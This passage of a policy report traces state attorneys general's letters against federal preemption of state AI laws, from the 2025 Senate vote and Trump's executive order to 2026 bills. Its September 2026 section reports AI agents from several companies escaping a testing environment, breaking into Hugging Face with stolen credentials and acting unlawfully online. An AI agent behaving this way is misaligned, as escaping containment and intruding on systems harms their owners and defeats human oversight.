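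Cruz's claim that the compromise would have passed is therefore believable, though "easily" is doubtful, since losing one more Republican would have defeated it and opposition was growing quickly. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that fought the moratorium, also thought it had a chance until hours before the vote. His comment appears in the Associated Press report *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025).

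Even then the bill had to return to the House, where Greene and some other members had said they would not accept a final bill containing the moratorium. The House passed the Senate's version by 218 votes to 214 on 3 July, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. Two more Republican defections would have produced a tie and defeated it. It is hard to say whether those members would have brought down Trump's main domestic bill over this one section. Trump signed the bill, without the moratorium, on 4 July.

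### How much the letter mattered

The senators who led the fight mentioned the attorneys general. On the floor, Blackburn regretted that she and Cruz had found no compromise to protect governors, state legislators, "our attorneys general" and the House members who had raised concerns. After the vote, Cantwell's statement on behalf of the Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, listed 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among those who had rallied against the provision. The senators were thus using the letter as evidence of opposition at the end of the fight, six weeks after the attorneys general sent it, though neither said that it had changed anyone's vote.

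News reports at the time also partly credited state officials. Brown and O'Brien wrote that the vote followed weeks of criticism from governors and state officials of both parties, and Axios listed attorneys general from red and blue states among many opponents. The Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025), published a few days later, put more weight on a campaign by conservatives, including Republican governors, lawmakers, think tanks and social groups, but did not name attorneys general as part of it.

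The officials claimed credit for the result. Tim Griffin, the Republican attorney general of Arkansas, linked it to the letter in his office's *Attorney General Griffin Applauds Removal of AI Regulatory Moratorium* and thanked his state's two senators "for their help". He did not say how they had helped, and both were among the 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium. Sanders, the state's governor, called the vote a "monumental win for Republican Governors".

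Cruz left Republican governors and attorneys general out of his list of opponents. The omission is weak evidence about their influence, because he was presenting the opposition as Chinese and left-wing, and naming Republican officials would have contradicted that description.

Blackburn's conduct is better evidence of the letter's influence because the outcome depended on her, but it is mixed. Five days after the letter she was already speaking against the moratorium, but the reason she gave was the ELVIS Act, which she would have wanted to defend anyway. Eleven days after appearing beside Skrmetti, her state's attorney general, she agreed to a five-year version, so his opposition was not enough to keep her from making a deal. Child safety groups and the burden clause seem to have ended that deal.

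Skrmetti may have made Blackburn more receptive to the 130 organizations' letter, however. Its argument about the compromise was much the same as the warning she had heard him give on 18 June. The compromise also named laws on unfair or deceptive practices, the statutes that attorneys general use most, as exempt. That may have been an attempt to meet their complaint, though nobody involved is on record as saying so.

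The letter's most likely effect was on other Republicans. Fifteen Republican attorneys general had opposed the moratorium before the Senate took it up, and their signatures made it harder to dismiss the opposition as a Democratic cause. This is an inference from the timing and the signatures. The governors' letter in June also made it easier for Republican senators to oppose the moratorium, and it had the advantage of arriving four days before the vote. Without the attorneys general's letter, the moratorium would probably still have failed, as long as Blackburn had still abandoned the deal.

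## The letter of 25 November 2025 and what followed

Supporters of preemption tried again in the autumn, this time with the president's open backing. On 18 November, Trump called on social media for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and told Congress to put it in the NDAA or pass a separate bill. Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, was already trying to add preemption to the NDAA, according to Axios' *Trump backs ban on state AI laws* (2025). Sacks led the White House's push. Meta, OpenAI, Google and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz also argued for a federal standard that would override state rules.

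Supporters never made clear what the ban would say, as Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) pointed out. *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried in Insurance Journal, describes several proposals in circulation, some of which would have replaced state rules with a narrow set of federal standards. The main objection raised in May, that the moratorium put nothing in place of state law, might therefore have applied only in part.

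Meanwhile, news outlets published a leaked draft of an executive order against state AI laws. The order would have set up a team in the Justice Department to sue states and withheld some federal money from them. On 21 November, Reuters reported that the White House had put the draft on hold.

### A shorter letter, with chatbots in it

NAAG sent the second letter to congressional leaders on 25 November. Two Democrats, Letitia James of New York and Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, led it with two Republicans, Derek Brown of Utah and John Formella of New Hampshire. Formella was the only one of the four who had also led the May letter.

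JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* quotes the signers' request that Congress "not inject an AI moratorium" into the defense bill. Much of the letter repeated the case made in May, including the list of state laws. Kelley Drye's *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban* describes it as a short follow-up whose new concern was chatbots that talk to children. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Opposing Potential Ban* (2025) describes chatbots that had deepened some users' delusions, held inappropriate conversations with children and, in the worst cases, encouraged suicidal thoughts. It also mentions scammers who use AI to convincingly impersonate older people's grandchildren.

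Reuters' *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress* reports the signers' warning that rushing to block state laws while Congress had no national standard in place "risks disastrous consequences for our communities". This was easier to defend than the May letter's claim that Americans would be "entirely unprotected". The signers now described new AI laws as "narrowly tailored" additions that "complement longstanding" bans on unfair and deceptive practices. They thus accepted that older laws provide some protection, the point on which the May letter had been weakest.

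But the letter's emphasis on children had a drawback, because Congress can exempt child safety laws more easily than other state AI laws, and Trump had already promised a standard that "protects children". Such an exemption would have addressed much of what was new in the letter while leaving state laws on hiring, rents or the safety of advanced models open to preemption.

### Changes among the signers

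The 36 signers came from 32 states, the District of Columbia, American Samoa, the Northern Mariana Islands and the US Virgin Islands. Reuters reported 35 states and the District, counting the three territories as states. The summary page of the National Association of Attorneys General (2025) lists "NE" (Nebraska), but the association's press release and North Carolina's both name Nevada.

Thirty-six is exactly the number that NAAG requires for an official letter.

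| | Signed in May only | Signed in November only |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | Colorado | |
| Republican | Arkansas, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Dakota, Virginia | Idaho |
| Territory | | Northern Mariana Islands |

Eleven Republicans signed the November letter, down from 15 on the earlier one. The law firm Cohen Seglias' *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority* counts the other signers as 22 Democrats and three independents from the territories.

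Trump had already endorsed the ban, which may have discouraged some Republicans from signing, but a missing signature is poor evidence that a state wanted preemption. Colorado's attorney general opposed the ban in his own letter. Arkansas's attorney general had welcomed the Senate's vote in July. Florida's attorney general signed neither letter, but the state's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, publicly opposed the ban on the same day that Trump endorsed it.

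Idaho's attorney general, Raúl Labrador, explained why he signed. He told The Spokesman-Review (*Attorneys general in Washington and Idaho object to latest attempt*) that Idaho's ban on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse had already produced a felony conviction, and that he would never support the federal government dictating how a state protects its citizens. The House moratorium, as revised in May, would have spared Idaho's ban because the ban carries criminal penalties. Labrador could not have known whether a version in the defense bill would do the same.

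### Weiser's letter and the case for one strong federal law

Phil Weiser, who had led the May letter, wrote separately to the same four congressional leaders. He said he wanted to emphasize some of his colleagues' points and add views drawn from Colorado's experience.

Weiser began by saying that he had recently met parents whose children died by suicide or overdose after using social media and AI chatbots, and that these parents urged lawmakers not to wait. He cited reports of chatbots that encouraged self-harm, drew children into sexual conversations or posed as licensed therapists. He then asked Congress for a law with clear, enforceable limits, adjusted to the risks that AI poses in different industries.

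Weiser thought a robust law of this kind could preempt most state rules, as long as state attorneys general could enforce it. He had held this view of privacy law since at least 2019, when he called a comprehensive federal statute the "first best solution" and pointed to the Dodd-Frank financial reform law, which state attorneys general can help enforce. But he warned that a broad moratorium without such a law might even give immunity to companies that use AI to cause harm.

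He wrote that Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination had "much room for improvement" and that he had asked the legislature to revise it. But he argued that a bad state law should be fixed, and that blocking every state from protecting consumers went much too far. He also called the draft executive order's threat to withhold money from Colorado unlawful and promised to go to court if Trump signed the order.

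James, by contrast, said when the November letter came out that "every state should be able to enact and enforce its own AI regulations". Four days earlier, Rob Bonta of California had written to Congress that federal AI law should be "a floor, not a ceiling" (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). He noted that 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies are in California.

If Congress required chatbot makers to respond when a user talks about suicide, New York might want to go further and keep some chatbots away from minors altogether. James and Bonta would allow that. Under Weiser's plan, New York could sue companies that broke the federal rule but probably could not add its own, so companies would have one set of rules enforced by many officials.

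The outcome then depends on the federal rule being good and staying good. Weiser's own example of a federal rule that aged badly is the immunity that Section 230 gives online platforms. James's approach avoids that risk but leaves the problem of differing state laws, which Weiser took more seriously than most of his colleagues did. Both could oppose the defense bill plan, because a ban on state laws without a strong federal law was unacceptable under either approach.

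### Why the ban stayed out of the defense bill

On 2 December, Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the ban. The compromise bill that negotiators released on 7 December did not include the ban.

The letter probably had little to do with this. Insurance Journal attributes the trouble to members of the defense committees in both chambers, who resisted a late addition to their bill. The defense bill was also a harder route than the budget bill, because Republicans needed Democratic votes to pass it in the Senate, and Democrats including Edward Markey and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts had written to colleagues opposing the ban.

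Republicans were divided too. In October, Hawley had called it "crazy" to preempt states that protect children from online exploitation. Mike Rounds of South Dakota preferred to let state laws stand at least until a national standard was in place, according to Roll Call's *Trump pledges executive action to counter state AI laws* (2025). South Dakota's attorney general was among those who had signed the May letter but not the November one.

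*AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, which MacKenzie wrote for the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, credited the removal to a coalition of state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers. More than 270 state lawmakers had sent Congress their own letter. Neither MacKenzie nor the two news reports mention the attorneys general. Their letter may still have had some effect, since Senate Majority Leader John Thune said on 2 December that the White House was looking for a text that "preserves states' rights", and Republican attorneys general had been raising that concern since May. But the letter came late and repeated an argument that senators already knew, and there was no obvious undecided Republican whom it might have helped to persuade, as there had been with Blackburn.

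Jackson's office had made a stronger claim, that he and the other attorneys general had "successfully defeated" the earlier proposal in the summer. They were one of many groups that opposed it, as the account of the Senate vote shows.

### The executive order

Trump announced on 8 December that he would act alone, and signed the order three days later. A letter to Congress could not have prevented this, because the president does not need a vote in Congress to give instructions to federal agencies. For the same reason, the order could not do what the moratorium would have done. A president cannot cancel a state law by decree, so the order relies on lawsuits, federal grants and agency rules. The text, Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave these main instructions:

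- The Justice Department had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. It had to include any that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" or that compel disclosures in breach of the Constitution.
- Commerce also had to make states with listed laws ineligible for the part of their BEAD money not needed to build networks, as far as federal law allows.
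- Other agencies had to consider making discretionary grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state law.

The broadband threat involved more money than the one in Cruz's bill. Broadband Breakfast put the leftover BEAD money at about $21 billion, an average of about $375 million for each of the 56 states and territories, compared with about $9 million each from Cruz's new fund. The administration's authority to withhold the BEAD money is less certain. A state could point out that Congress considered a similar condition and that the Senate voted almost unanimously to remove it.

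The order singles out Colorado, arguing that the state's ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results" so that protected groups don't fare worse. The FTC instruction rests on the same theory, that a state requiring a model to give untrue answers is requiring deception, which federal law forbids. The theory fits Colorado's law badly, though it might fit a law that made a chatbot misstate facts. A ranking of job applicants is mostly a judgment about whom to prefer, and changing it does not necessarily deceive anyone. An FTC policy statement also would not bind a court.

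The order exempts child safety, data center infrastructure, and states' own purchase and use of AI, but only from the preemption law that Trump's advisers were to draft for Congress. The task force and the funding conditions have no such exemptions. The attorneys general therefore won a concession on child safety, their strongest new argument, but only in the one part of the order that could not take effect without Congress.

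After the order, the Justice Department set up its task force, one of several actions listed in AI Law Wiki's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The attorneys general turned from Congress to federal agencies. On 18 December, Bonta and 23 others filed a comment with the FCC, which had asked in September whether it might override state AI laws, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

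The FCC can set aside state rules that effectively prevent companies from building telecommunications networks. In a comment quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC*, the attorneys general replied that this power could not plausibly cover "decisions made by software" unless the FCC meant to regulate the whole economy, "from self-driving cars to the practice of law". Theirs seems the better argument, since a law on chatbots or hiring software does not stop a company from laying cable.

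### Preemption bills in 2026

Preemption came back in Congress in bills that would also have created federal rules, several of them about children. On 11 February 2026, Skrmetti and a coalition of 40 attorneys general backed the Kids Online Safety Act but objected to the "expansive preemption language" in the House version, according to *Attorney General Skrmetti Urges Congress to Pass Kids Online Safety Act* (Tennessee Attorney General's Office, 2026).

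On 26 May, 44 attorneys general sent a letter opposing another House bill, the KIDS Act (National Association of Attorneys General, *Bipartisan Coalition Opposes KIDS Act*). They wrote that it would broadly preempt state law and lacked a comprehensive duty of care, meaning a general obligation on platforms to prevent harm to minors. Washington's attorney general said that the preemption extended to state laws on AI chatbots (Islands' Sounder, 2026). The signers preferred the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, which includes provisions to preserve state enforcement.

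The signers included Alabama, Georgia, Missouri, Nebraska, West Virginia and Wyoming, which had signed neither letter of 2025. Arkansas, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Virginia, which had signed the first letter of 2025 but not the November one, also signed. Republican attorneys general were evidently still willing to oppose federal preemption when it threatened child safety laws, even under a Republican president.

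A broader proposal followed on 4 June, when Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years, although Trahan had opposed the ten-year moratorium a year earlier. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would also write existing federal AI programs into law. This answered part of the objection to the 2025 moratorium, and states would have a much shorter wait if the federal rules turned out badly.

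Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Two weeks later, more than 130 unions, consumer groups and other organizations sent congressional leaders a letter asking them to reject it, warning that it would "effectively kill state AI safeguards", according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026).

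### The September 2026 letter and the midterms

By September 2026, the attorneys general were asking Congress to do much more than leave state law alone. The Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) describes the incidents that prompted a letter from 26 attorneys general on 24 September. In July, the AI company Hugging Face reported an attack by an unknown party. Within a week, OpenAI admitted that its own AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face with stolen credentials. Anthropic and Meta then acknowledged that some of their agents had also reached the open web and acted unlawfully.

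The signers asked for federal oversight of safety testing, government-led investigations of incidents, with the findings made public, and safety decisions made by people "unburdened by profit maximization". They also wanted international cooperation to pace AI development and prevent harmful superintelligence. They demanded that Congress not preempt state laws and that state officials have full authority to enforce federal AI laws. They said they were already working to hold AI companies to account under state law, but that "federal oversight is urgently needed to prevent future disasters" (ABC News, *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI*, 2026).

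This was a far narrower coalition. Only one Republican state attorney general, Oklahoma's, signed. Two of the four attorneys general who led the November letter, those of New Hampshire and Utah, did not sign, and neither did Skrmetti. The letter had 26 signatories, ten short of NAAG's threshold. The letter also included a request for a large new federal role in AI safety, which many Republicans might have disliked for other reasons, so the drop does not show that they had come to support preemption.

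Colorado signed ten months after Weiser told Congress that the best framework would preempt state law in most areas. The September demand contradicts that position. He may have changed his mind, or accepted a line he disliked in order to join a letter he otherwise supported.

The same month, McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI but might not do it quickly. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills that members had introduced in the two chambers. Democrats then won both houses in the November midterms and take control in January 2027. Bills the outgoing Congress has not passed will lapse, so sponsors of a three-year preemption would have to start again. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state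 laws to outlast the election but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. Trump would still have to sign it, unless two-thirds of each house voted to override his veto.
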